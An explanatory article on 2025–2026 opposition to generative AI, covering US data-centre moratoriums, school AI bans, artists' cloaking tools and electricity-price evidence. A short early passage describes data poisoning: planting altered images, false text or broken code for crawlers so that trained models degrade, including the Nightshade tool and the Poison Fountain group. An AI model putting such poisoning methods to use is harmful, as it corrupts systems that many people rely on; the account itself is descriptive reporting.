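# Public opposition to generative AI in 2025–2026: data-centre moratoriums, school bans and data poisoning

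## What the opposition is and how it grew

Public opposition to generative AI consists of many separate campaigns, most in the United States, to slow the technology, keep it out of particular places or damage it. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of human-made examples. The best-known product is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. People objected to generative AI from the start, but in 2025 and 2026 they organised, and public bodies began to act on their demands.

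By late July 2026 at least 100 localities had approved pauses on the construction of data centres, which house the computers that store and process data and train and run AI models. At least 15 states had weighed such pauses, according to *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Around the start of September the school systems of New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest in the US, stopped most pupils from using AI at school, according to Axios's *AI backlash comes to the classroom*. Meanwhile, some artists and website owners were altering their own pictures and pages to make them bad training material for AI.

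### What generative AI depends on

Generative AI depends on people outside the industry for places to put its computers, permission to be used in classrooms, and examples to learn from. Opponents challenge the first through zoning disputes, the second through school rules, and the third by doctoring drawings that AI models may be trained on.

A generative model learns from examples. It starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. During training, a computer gives the model an example with some part missing or obscured (such as the next word of a sentence, or a picture under visual noise), compares the model's guess with the original, and adjusts the numbers so that the next guess will be slightly closer. After a huge number of these steps, the model can produce new text or images that share the patterns of the examples.

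Engineers call the examples training data, and much of it comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers collect it automatically by downloading a page, following its links, and downloading those pages too. A site's owner can post a file asking crawlers to stay away, but whoever runs the crawler can ignore it. Taking a picture down later doesn't help an artist much, because a model already trained on a copy keeps what it learned. Data poisoning relies on the control that owners still have over what crawlers find on their pages.

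Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and every later question to the model takes more computation. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the building needs cooling, which often uses water. According to Brookings, the largest sites, known as hyperscale data centres, often span several football fields.

A data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and in the United States a town or county often has a say in at least one of these. Residents can object at the local meeting if they hear about it in time. In some cases local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements with the developers, as Volcovici and Baertlein reported in *US data center protests go national as backlash grows* (2026).

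AI first reached classrooms through pupils who used ChatGPT for homework. Suppliers then added AI to products that schools already had. Google's Gemini, for example, can appear when a pupil runs a search on a school laptop, according to Axios. The school campaigns are mostly about student-facing AI, meaning tools for pupils rather than teachers. A district can switch things off on its own devices, accounts and network, but not on a phone at home. Even on the district's own devices, the AI may be part of software that teachers need for something else.

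### Moratoriums, bans, cloaking and poisoning

A moratorium is a temporary halt, unlike a ban, which has no end date. News coverage mixes up the two. Axios described the New York City and Los Angeles rules together as "sweeping AI bans", although Los Angeles adopted a moratorium for the 2026–27 school year. The two require different arguments. Someone who proposes a moratorium can claim to want only the time to write proper rules, but then has to explain what will happen during that time. Someone who proposes a ban has to show that no rules would be good enough. Brookings found that most places pushing back against data centres have chosen moratoriums and only a few have introduced longer-term bans.

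Cloaking and data poisoning are also easy to confuse, since both can involve a perturbation, a small change to a file that is meant to be hard for people to notice but to alter what a model learns from it. An artist cloaks a drawing to stop a model from imitating their style, without trying to harm the model's other abilities. Someone who poisons data wants to make the model worse for everyone who uses it, so they place altered or false material in its training data. Researchers at the University of Chicago built Glaze for cloaking and Nightshade for poisoning. Poison can be an altered image, but it can also be false text or broken code on a web page.

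### How much electricity is a megawatt?

Lawmakers and journalists measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which works out to an average draw of about 1.2 kilowatts (kW) over the year's 8,760 hours.

| Data centre's power | Arithmetic | Homes with the same average demand |
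|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 50,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW | about 42,000 |
| 300 MW | 300,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW | 250,000 |
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW | about 830,000 |

New York's statewide pause covers data centres of 50 MW or more. A 50 MW data centre could use as much electricity as all the homes in a city of about 100,000 people, assuming 2.5 people per home.

*Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek story reprinted by the Miami Herald, describes two data centres of very different sizes. A 33 MW data centre in Vernon, California, stands among warehouses and would fall under New York's threshold. The 1.4 GW project in Saline Township, Michigan, part of OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate programme, would use as much power as nearly 1.2 million homes.

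(All of these figures assume that a data centre runs at its full rating around the clock, which overstates things. At 80% of its rating, a 1 GW site matches about 670,000 homes.)

### From 2023 to November 2026

- January 2023: New York City's schools block ChatGPT on their devices and networks, a rule they drop in May.
- January 2023: after weeks of "No to AI" protest images on the portfolio site ArtStation, three artists sue the companies behind several image generators.
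- March 2023: the Chicago researchers release Glaze.
- May 2023: Hollywood's screenwriters go on strike, with limits on AI among their demands.
- January 2024: the Chicago researchers release Nightshade.
- June 2025: the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, gives notice that it will sue Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis.
- January 2026: an anonymous group starts Poison Fountain, which supplies spoiled text and code for AI crawlers to collect.
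- First half of 2026: Maine's legislature passes a data-centre moratorium and the governor vetoes it.
- 23 May 2026: protesters rally at Utah's capitol against a data centre planned for Box Elder County.
- Mid-2026: New York becomes the first state to impose a pause.
- 18 July 2026: opponents of data centres hold protests in 42 states on one day.
- Start of September 2026: New York City and Los Angeles restrict AI in their schools.
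- 3 November 2026: voters in several states decide local ballot measures on data centres, and mostly side against the industry.

Early objections to generative AI concerned the use of people's work to train it, the work it might replace, and pupils using it to write essays. From 2025, data centres drew much of the anger, though disputes over them are older than ChatGPT. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* (Rogers, 2026) counts among the clearest victories one in a Dutch town that few foreigners had heard of before 2021. Generative AI increased the number and size of data-centre projects, and gave people who already disliked the technology something nearby to oppose.

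In the United States, towns and counties acted first, and Volcovici and Baertlein described state and national politicians as scrambling to keep up. By August 2026 both parties were campaigning on data centres. In Pennsylvania's race for governor, the Democrat Josh Shapiro ran an advertisement calling the Republican Stacy Garrity the "number one fan of data centers", while Garrity's blamed Shapiro for "data centers in our backyards" (Alexander, *American opposition to AI grows*, 2026).

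Congress has done less. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause AI data centres with peak loads above 20 MW (about 17,000 homes by the same arithmetic) until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. Brookings judged in July that the bill had gained relatively little traction, partly because members of both parties feared falling behind China. The bill is unusual in using construction as leverage over AI in general. Towns that halt construction generally want to settle something about the site, such as its water supply or noise.

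### Who the opponents are

Residents near proposed sites are the most visible group, and some of them would accept a data centre on the right terms. Elizabeth Bauer, an activist in Frederick County, Maryland, had accepted a large Amazon project there until it grew about 1,000 acres beyond the original plan, according to *US citizens are ramping up pressure on data centers* (Kubersky, 2026). Many residents also object as ratepayers, the customers who pay an electric utility's regulated prices, because they expect to pay for new power lines and plants. Environmental groups care about emissions and water wherever the site is. In Memphis, residents shared the concern about emissions. They already faced a high risk of cancer and feared that xAI's turbines would make the air worse, and a community organisation began to monitor the pollution itself.

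Parents have different worries. Nicki Petrossi, a co-founder of the Tech-Safe Learning Coalition, told Axios that one parent called today's children "the guinea pig generation". Teachers' unions have to consider their members' working conditions as well as pupils, and not all teachers want the tools removed. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, argued in the same article that AI helps pupils with special needs and those learning English.

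Artists mostly want to be asked for consent, to be paid, or to be left out of the training data. Website owners similarly object to crawlers that take their pages without permission. Some opponents fear advanced AI itself, including the possibility that it could kill everyone. They may not object to a data centre's noise or water use, and a quiet, solar-powered one would worry them just as much. In London, demonstrators against unregulated AI and data centres marched towards Meta's offices behind a banner that read "Pull the plug".

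Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada, argues in the Miami Herald story that these people share a set of grievances but are not a "movement". That seems right about their aims, but it understates their organising, since Brookings describes hundreds of local groups in cities, suburbs and the countryside. Brookings also rejects the claim that Chinese propaganda created the opposition, arguing that people's concerns about electricity, water and the environment are genuine.

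Alexander points out that in a July 2026 Fox News poll, opponents of data centres most often cited energy and water as their reasons, and far fewer cited dislike of AI. Natalie Kerby of AI Forensics, a group that investigates AI companies, sees more of a connection between the opposition and AI. In the Miami Herald story, Kerby described data centres as a target for distrust of AI because they bring environmental, energy and economic worries together.

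The poll is better evidence about motives because the answers come from the opponents, but it may still understate how much AI itself motivates them. A zoning board can weigh traffic and water use, but it can hardly refuse a permit because chatbots might take people's jobs, so campaigners have good reason to talk about water. Bove (2026) reports in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. That fits a national grievance better than a purely local one, although few Americans of any opinion may live near a data centre.

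### The protests of 18 July 2026

On 18 July 2026 opponents held 142 protests in 42 US states, the first attempt at a nationwide day of action against data centres, according to Reuters' *Data center opponents stage 142 protests across 42 US states* (2026). Texas had 18 of them, Georgia 11 and California eight. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the day and had announced it a month earlier in Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). Its co-founder Amy Kremer, who helped to lead the Tea Party, the right-wing populist movement that emerged in 2009, compared the new campaign to it. Her announcement opposed both data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", as quoted in TechRadar's *US conservatives organize nationwide day of protest*.

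The day's protests were more impressive for their geographical spread than for their turnout. Nobody had a national attendance figure, but the crowds that reporters described were small. About a dozen people came in each of Atlanta and Tyler, Texas, and around 50 turned out in Imperial County, California, in temperatures above 100°F (38°C). The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But* has an eyewitness account of dozens more in heavy rain in Kenilworth, New Jersey. At an average of 50 people each, the 142 protests would have drawn about 7,000 in total, which is very few for a national protest, though a handful of big rallies would raise that total a good deal.

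The organisers differed in their politics and their aims. A conservative group had called the protests, but the local organisers included a left-leaning Californian, Ivan DelSol, and a self-described "political nomad" in Texas, Eva Cardona. DelSol objected to a project that could take 260 million gallons a year from the Colorado River, while Cardona was concerned about the rapid growth of unregulated AI. Kremer and some other organisers told Reuters that they do not support moratoriums like New York's. The demands from the groups involved included openness about new projects, well-paid union jobs, and some way to hold developers to their promises.

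Prosecutors and police have also linked a few acts of violence to the opposition. CBS News reported that in April 2026 someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". The Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that four days later a man who had written about AI's risk to humanity attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home, and that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. No court had established either allegation when Veilleux-Lepage discussed both cases that month in *Beyond Misuse*, a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The Miami Herald story describes most of the opposition as peaceful.

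## How towns and counties pause data-centre construction

Most of the opposition's successes have come from town boards, city councils and county commissions. In much of the United States, these bodies decide what owners may build on their land, though they have no authority over AI. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

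### How a local moratorium works

A moratorium relies on zoning, the power states give local governments to divide land into districts and decide which uses each district allows. For example, the Town of York in western New York cites several sources of authority for its draft moratorium, *Proposed Local Law No. 3 of 2026* (2026). These are the state constitution, a home-rule law that lets municipalities pass their own laws, and the sections of the Town Law about changing zoning rules.

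A town has little ground to refuse a use that its zoning already allows. Many towns drew their industrial districts before anyone was proposing hyperscale data centres, so a huge one may count as an ordinary industrial building. The town can write stricter rules, but that takes months, and a developer who hears about them has a strong incentive to apply first. In many states, a project that already has its permits can go ahead under the old rules. A moratorium prevents this by halting approvals while the town writes the new rules.

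County governments have imposed pauses in Georgia and Maryland, but in New York it is mostly towns that do so. In June 2026, St. Lawrence County's legislators passed a resolution urging their municipalities to consider moratoriums, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research centre in Albany. Typically, an elected board asks its lawyer to draft the moratorium, an appointed planning board gives an opinion, residents speak at a public hearing, and the elected board votes.

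California cities can move faster by adopting a 45-day "urgency" moratorium, which they can then extend to a total of about two years, as Adhikari explains in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (2026). Adhikari works for GatherGov, a company that monitors local-government meetings and markets the results to developers.

Most pauses last six to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a dataset by the researcher Michael Bommarito. Adhikari found that the most common first term was 12 months. Some are shorter. Morgan County, Georgia, gave its staff 120 days to write an ordinance.

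York's draft would stop the town from issuing land-use approvals and building permits for data centres. DeKalb County, near Atlanta, also froze expansions of existing ones, according to AJC's *DeKalb extends data center moratorium 6 months* (2025). Neither kind of pause stops a developer from buying land or asking for a grid connection.

Moratoriums usually exempt projects that already have approval. The pause in Reno, Nevada, exempted existing data centres, those under construction and two named projects, one of which the city had recently approved, according to the news site Missoula Current. Local governments differ on projects still waiting for approval. Orangetown, New York, exempted Databank's second data centre, which was already before the planning board, as Guerra reported in *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (2026). In Clay County, Florida, the planning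 commission confirmed that officials could not approve pending applications during the moratorium. For residents who organised against a particular project, whether the pause covers pending applications can matter more than how long it lasts.

A moratorium can end in several ways:

- **New rules.** Social Circle, Georgia, let its moratorium lapse once it had passed regulations for data centres.
- **Extension.** Baltimore County's council added a year in September 2026, as Bansil reported in *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (2026). DeKalb County added six months in December 2025 and later extended its pause to March 2027.
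- **Repeal or expiry.** By early September 2026 Adhikari had found five repeals and three expiries that year.
- **A permanent ban.** San Marcos, Texas, voted 4–3 in June 2026 to exclude data centres from every zoning district.

It is too early to know how data-centre moratoriums will most often end. Local officials and residents rarely mentioned them in meetings before 2026, and a 12-month pause adopted in summer 2026 will run until summer 2027.

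Some officials want to regulate data centres without pausing construction. One speaker at Reno's council promised to support every regulation that would protect the city's resources but refused to support a moratorium. The council voted unanimously to start writing regulations. This approach allows the race described above, because developers can keep applying while the council works. Brookings argued that a pause does little good unless officials use it to gather data, open up the process and negotiate benefits for residents.

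### What makes a moratorium vulnerable in court

According to Adhikari, courts generally accept a moratorium that has an end date and accompanies real planning work, but become sceptical when it looks like an indefinite ban. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), which concerned a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe. The court declined to treat every such halt as a seizure of property that requires compensation, but suggested that judges should look more closely at one lasting more than a year. A town therefore has a stronger case if it holds meetings and drafts rules during the pause than if it renews the pause without having made progress.

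Developers can get a moratorium lifted without winning a judgment. Olive Branch, Mississippi, overturned its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its own after a developer sued for $100 million. These cases show more about what small governments can afford than about what the law allows. A court also reportedly invalidated a one-year moratorium in Imperial County, California. State legislatures also threaten moratoriums, since they can take back the power they gave local governments.

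Procedure can also undo a vote. In Lansing, New York, TeraWulf wants to build a 300 MW data centre near Cayuga Lake. On 18 November 2026 the town board voted 3–2 for a zoning change that would prohibit data centres and cryptocurrency mines, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). The change went further than the moratorium on some kinds of construction that the board had been working on a year earlier, reported in Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing Town Board moves forward with construction moratorium*.

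However, landowners had filed a protest petition. Under New York's Town Law, a valid protest by the owners of at least a fifth of the affected land raises the requirement to three-quarters of the board, or four votes out of five. The town's lawyers were still checking the petition after the vote. In a press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), members of the local group FLX Strong called the rule undemocratic because it gives land more weight than people. Its defenders could answer that a zoning change costs landowners more than anyone else. In New York, a ban passed by a bare majority is more vulnerable to a protest petition than one with broader support on the board.

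### Lysander, New York

In May 2025 Ranalli Super DC applied to New York's grid operator to connect a 300 MW data centre in Lysander, a town near Syracuse in Onondaga County, according to CNY Signal's *Auburn Council Votes Unanimously to Back New York Data Center Moratorium*. The site covers about 120 acres of industrial land. The town's supervisor, Kevin Rode, said a data centre would be "an allowed use" on an industrial parcel under the existing zoning.

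In *Moratorium Preventing Data Center in Lysander, NY*, Citizens Against Lysander Data Center asked for a temporary halt and pointed out that the project's site was next to a wildlife area. The group said the project would use enough power for 200,000 homes, but average household use implies 250,000. By 18 April 2026, a petition against the project had more than 1,600 signatures.

On 16 April the town board authorised its attorney to draft a moratorium (Moratorium Nation, *New York Moratoria*). Eight days later, on 24 April, it voted 4–0 to refer the draft to the planning board (Town of Lysander, *Data Center Moratorium Updates*, 2026). The Onondaga County Department of Planning (2026) also had to review the draft, and did so under a procedure for generally routine matters.

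The planning board met for nine minutes on 27 April. Its minutes, the Town of Lysander's *Planning Board Meeting* (2026), contain the clearest argument for the pause. Steve Darcangelo, a member, said that owners should be able to use their land as its zoning allows. But he thought that the people who created the industrial zone had probably never considered anything like a data centre, which he compared to a solar farm or a small nuclear reactor. Another member, Matt Hunt, had helped to revise the town's land-use plan three or four years earlier, when data centres weren't "on anyone's radar". The board voted 5–0 to recommend the moratorium.

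More than 350 residents came to the town board's meeting on 7 May, according to the Rockefeller Institute. The minutes, published by the Town of Lysander (2026), give no attendance figure, but someone at the meeting suggested a different venue because the auditorium could not hold everyone. The public hearing lasted 33 minutes. Rode limited it to the moratorium and excluded discussion of the merits of data centres. Before the residents spoke, every board member present said they would vote for the moratorium.

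Residents talked about noise, energy, traffic and the environment anyway. Some asked whether the town could sign non-disclosure agreements with a developer, and Rode replied that state law did not allow the board to. One asked why the pause was only six months long. Rode thought six months would be enough to draft regulations, and said the board could extend the pause if necessary. The board adopted the pause 4–0. It expires on 7 November 2026, and violations carry a penalty of $1,000 a day.

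Lysander was in a better position than Orangetown because it had acted before anyone filed a formal application with it. It also set up an advisory committee, and the Town of Lysander's *Data Center Information* (2026) includes the committee's membership among its documents dated June. By late July the committee was waiting for a consultant's wording for a noise ordinance and had started on water and community benefits, according to the agenda of the town's *Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026). Its organisers thought it prudent to have a list of demands ready in case a data centre ever won approval, but insisted that they were not trying to justify one.

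In October, Onondaga County chose a firm to study data centres and inform local governments about the pros and cons (Willis, *Onondaga County chooses firm to conduct data center study*, 2026). Lysander's committee met almost every Friday in October and November, mostly to discuss the environment. According to the town's notices, it scheduled another meeting for 4 December, four weeks after the moratorium was originally due to expire. The notices do not show whether the board extended the pause.

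Six months was therefore too short for the committee to finish its work. The town had some warning of this from an earlier moratorium on large battery-storage systems. By June 2026 that pause had lasted about two and a half years, and the board was considering another six months, according to minutes from the Town of Lysander (2026). If the data-centre moratorium expired, it would matter less than in May, because New York began a statewide pause on environmental permits in July and a 300 MW project is well above its threshold.

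### Caledonia and Charlotte

Some projects end without a moratorium. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up a 244-acre site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, citing community feedback, though it said it still hoped to find another site in the area. The company needed the village to rezone the land, so opponents only had to persuade officials to turn down the request. In Lysander the zoning already allowed a data centre, so the town had to change its rules to stop one.

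In Wake County, North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its applications to annex and rezone land for a 250 MW data centre. The developer blamed changes to the zoning ordinance that had delayed the project, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026). The withdrawal also followed protests and petitions, so it is hard to say how much opponents contributed to it.

Large cities have used moratoriums too. In June 2026 the council of Charlotte, North Carolina, voted unanimously for a 150-day pause because of worries about rising electricity and water prices, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds*. The pause, slightly shorter than Lysander's, allowed existing projects to continue. Denver chose a one-year moratorium, which officials and residents elsewhere now cite as a precedent.

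### How many local governments have acted

Published counts for 2026 range from 76 to 632, mainly because they include different things. The lowest comes from a tracker run by the National League of Cities, an association of local governments, and described by Route Fifty. Others come from The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom* and from the news outlet Heatmap, whose count appears in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*.

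| Date in 2026 | Source | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Moratorium Nation | 222, of which 148 in force | Pauses on data centres, batteries, solar, wind or cryptocurrency mining, including proposed and expired ones |
| June | The Information | Over 300 | Bans and moratoriums |
| July | Brookings | At least 100 | Pauses that localities had approved |
| August | Heatmap, in Georgetown Climate Center | Over 530 | Local laws that ban or restrict data centres |
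| September | Adhikari, for GatherGov | 632 | Places that had taken a formal step, from a staff study to an extension |
| Second half of year | National League of Cities, in Route Fifty | At least 76 | Attempts at a moratorium or ban, most of them successful |

GatherGov's headline number is the easiest to misread because it includes places that had only proposed or looked into a moratorium. Only 270 of the places had adopted one since January, and another 25 had extended one. Another 120 had formally introduced a proposal, and 232 had only asked staff or lawyers to look into it. These categories add up to 647, so GatherGov apparently counted some places twice. Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet sorted the discussions into stages. GatherGov sells warnings about moratoriums, so it also has a commercial interest in a large number.

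The League's tracker, by contrast, is far from exhaustive, as Route Fifty noted. It lists 76 places across the country, but Georgia Tech researchers found almost 40 local governments with approved moratoriums in Georgia alone. Heatmap's figure also covers laws that restrict data centres without pausing them. The League found at least 28 local governments that had passed ordinances on data centres, including zoning changes.

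By early September, probably around 300 local governments had adopted or extended a pause that year. GatherGov may have missed some in places it does not monitor, and some of the 300 pauses were no longer in force. The company follows more than 9,000 cities and counties, so about 3% of them had adopted or extended a moratorium. That share is small, but most places have no large data centre on the way, and moratoriums came up at meetings more often every month through August.

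Moratoriums have spread quickly partly because places copy one another. Adhikari found 88 places where officials or residents referred directly to a moratorium elsewhere, often in the next town. El Monte, California, used neighbouring Montebello's ordinance as a template. Adhikari also argues that places facing a live application tend to choose bans, while those acting early choose pauses. The cases in this section fit this pattern poorly. San Marcos banned data centres when none were proposed inside the city, and Lysander chose a pause while a 300 MW project was waiting for a grid connection.

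### The organisers

The research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 at the end of March 2026, in 49 states, according to Rogelberg. The figures include groups of any size, and some of the increase may come from groups becoming easier to find. But Miquel Vila, the firm's lead researcher, was struck by how much larger the groups had become.

Many groups form around one site, as Citizens Against Lysander Data Center did. The firm found that some campaigns started from a rumour alone, before any developer had filed plans. Vila observed that rural residents have little experience of large data centres, which makes hearings more heated and harder for local politicians to manage.

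Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) describes statewide and national groups concerned with energy, water, land and household bills entering what had been neighbourhood disputes. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups. Organisers from Food and Water Watch, a national environmental group, joined residents outside a planning meeting in Orangetown. Vila expects some of these campaigns to rely less on protest and more on lawyers.

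Ideas also spread between towns without the help of any national organisation. In July 2026 a resident of Auburn, New York, asked the city council to support a statewide moratorium and cited Lysander as a warning, saying that thousands of people had packed meetings there. The Auburn council voted unanimously in favour.

### The charge of foreign influence

Some supporters of data centres argue that the opposition is partly a foreign creation. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion data-centre project in Utah, has claimed that Chinese entities fund national organisations opposing such projects to make data centres look unpopular. O'Leary has a financial interest in the claim, but it could still be true. A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI would have a motive to pay for opposition.

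Experts told Rogelberg that the opposition was organic and that little evidence supported the claim of Chinese interference. Brookings also rejects that claim.

Proof that a national organisation had taken Chinese money would be a serious matter for that organisation, and it might explain some advertising or legal help. It would not explain why hundreds of people went to a town meeting in Lysander about a site a few miles from their homes, or why a planning board of five local appointees supported them without a dissenting vote. To show that foreign influence drives the opposition, someone would need to find local campaigns that began with foreign money or propaganda and would not have existed otherwise.

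## Electricity bills, water and jobs: what the evidence shows

People who speak against data centres at town meetings mostly warn of higher electricity bills, strained water supplies, noise and dirty air, and object to tax breaks for companies that will create very few permanent jobs. The evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others. The data on electricity bills are the best, but the effect is also the most complicated, because a data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' bills.

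### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

A utility has to pay for its power plants, lines and substations however much electricity it sells, and it recovers these fixed costs through its prices. A data centre buys so much electricity that it can cover part of the fixed costs, leaving less for other customers to pay. But it may also need new lines, substations and power plants, and the utility may charge all its customers for them.

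The table shows both effects for an imaginary utility, using illustrative numbers. The utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year. Its existing customers buy 10 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, and the average home uses 10.5 MWh. A 300 MW data centre running at 80% of its capacity would buy another 2.1 million MWh a year. Large customers usually pay less per unit than households, so suppose this one pays $50 per MWh towards fixed costs, or $105 million a year. The upgrades it needs cost $150 million a year.

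| Case | Fixed costs left for existing customers | Average home's share per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1,000 million | $1,050 | |
| It arrives and needs no upgrades | $895 million | $940 | −$110 |
| It arrives and all ratepayers share the upgrades | $1,045 million | $1,097 | +$47 |
| It arrives and pays for its upgrades on top of its usual charges | $895 million | $940 | −$110 |
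| The utility builds the upgrades but the data centre never opens | $1,150 million | $1,208 | +$158 |

If everyone shares the cost of the upgrades, this data centre lowers other people's bills only when that cost is less than $105 million a year. The worst result is a data centre that never opens, which economists call a stranded investment.

Even in the good cases, households save money only if regulators reset the utility's prices. Some utilities ask regulators to combine their new, higher costs with old, lower sales figures, which keeps prices up, as Burgess (2026) argues in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*

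In some regions, a data centre can also raise bills through a capacity market. The best-known example is PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and for Washington, DC. PJM forecasts how much power people will need at the busiest times of a future year, then holds an auction in which power plant owners offer to have capacity ready to meet that need. Every selected plant gets the same price, which depends on the most expensive offer PJM has to accept.

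Suppose a region needs 100 units of capacity at $10 each, for a total of $1,000. Data centres then add 10 units of demand, and the grid operator has to accept an offer at $15, which becomes the price of all 110 units. The total rises to $1,650. The data centres pay $150 of that, and everyone else pays $1,500, or $500 more than before for the same capacity. Most of the extra money goes to the owners of plants that already existed.

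### What has happened to prices

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets, estimates what each auction would have cost without data centres. According to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation from July, they were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions they added $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges. (Data centres pay part of this themselves, so the whole sum isn't a transfer from households.)

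Customers have not yet paid most of that money, because they pay for capacity during the year an auction covers, and the latest auction covered the year beginning in June 2028. In the first half of 2026, data centres added $11.11 to the cost of each MWh of wholesale power through the capacity market, or 9.7% of the $114.50 total. For a home that uses 10.5 MWh a year, that would be about $117 a year, or $10 a month, if suppliers passed the cost on evenly. A later estimate, which ran through July, was slightly lower at $10.48 per MWh. Utility Dive (2026), a trade news site, pointed out that neither estimate includes any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or of transmission.

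By this measure, data centres were not the main reason wholesale power became more expensive. The total cost per MWh rose by 50% in a year, from $76.16 to $114.50, although PJM's customers used only 2.5% more electricity. The $11.11 is less than a third of that rise. Higher energy prices account for about 61% of it, and they were highest in January, when the total cost reached $191 per MWh.

In August, Monitoring Analytics (2026) traced 35% of the increase in energy prices to fuel and similar costs. Another 45% came from penalties that PJM's software adds to the price when a power line reaches its limit. Monitoring Analytics thinks PJM often applies these penalties incorrectly. Data centres may have helped fill those lines, so their true effect could be larger than $11.11.

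Much of the capacity cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction to data centres, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If developers cancel the unbuilt ones, customers will have paid higher prices because of demand that never came.

PJM had planned a separate purchase of 6,800 MW of new supply, mainly because of data centres. By November 2026, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought it might need as little as 630 MW, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later that month, state ratepayer advocates and PJM's market monitor urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM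 urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction, so that a high price there would not affect anyone else.

National prices look less alarming. The most widely used comparison of what customers pay is *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government research centre. The July 2026 version covers prices through 2025. Average rates rose 2.6% faster than inflation that year but were only 3% higher than in 2019 after inflation, according to Utility Dive (2026). Before adjusting for inflation, residential rates had risen 33% since 2019, more than commercial rates (26%) or industrial rates (27%).

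An LBNL article published in 2025 found that prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, as one would expect if more customers were sharing the fixed costs. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a consultancy's review, notes that the PJM region was an exception. It also cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average rise in rates in some US counties after their first data centre arrived.

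LBNL and the monitor seem to disagree mainly because they compare different things. The monitor compares PJM's costs with an estimate of what they would have been without data centres. LBNL compares actual retail prices between states and years, and many of those states had spare generating capacity. Prices can stay level after inflation and still be higher than they would have been without data centres. LBNL's data also cover only the first seven months of PJM's much higher capacity prices, which took effect in June 2025. And a planned data centre can raise auction prices, but it contributes nothing to fixed costs until it starts buying electricity.

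Average electricity prices also don't show how much each type of customer pays. If a large data centre starts buying power from a utility at a low price per unit, the utility's average price falls even if no household pays less.

The evidence supports opponents' claim that data centres raise bills in PJM, where they have probably added roughly $10 to an average home's monthly electricity costs so far. It does not show that they have raised bills across the United States. But the national evidence comes from a period of slow growth, with US electricity use rising only 6% between 2019 and 2025, from 3,813 to 4,051 terawatt-hours, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. PJM may be a better guide to what happens when data centres are added faster than power plants. Wiser (2025), a researcher at LBNL, said of data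 centres' effect on prices, "It could go either way".

### Special tariffs and company pledges

A state can protect households by giving very large customers their own tariff, a utility's official schedule of prices and conditions. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator created one for customers that need 25 MW or more. They must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contract for and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. They must also sign contracts for at least 14 years and post millions of dollars in collateral per megawatt, according to Klaus and MacCarthy's (2026) Brookings commentary, *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*. In Ohio, large customers must reimburse the utility for all of its construction costs.

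Minimum payments matter most if a data centre closes early or never opens. Suppose the $150 million of upgrades in the illustrative table were split equally between generation and lines. Under Virginia's percentages, the data centre would owe about $109 million a year whether or not it opened. Other customers would have to cover the remaining $41 million, and the average home would pay about $43 extra a year instead of $158.

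A state tariff has much less effect on capacity prices, because PJM's auctions set them across state borders. Households in Maryland can pay more because of data centres in Virginia, even if Virginia's tariff is well written. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) describes data centres as the main cause of the risk that the region will run short of power, and calls for regional and state changes to make data centres bear the costs.

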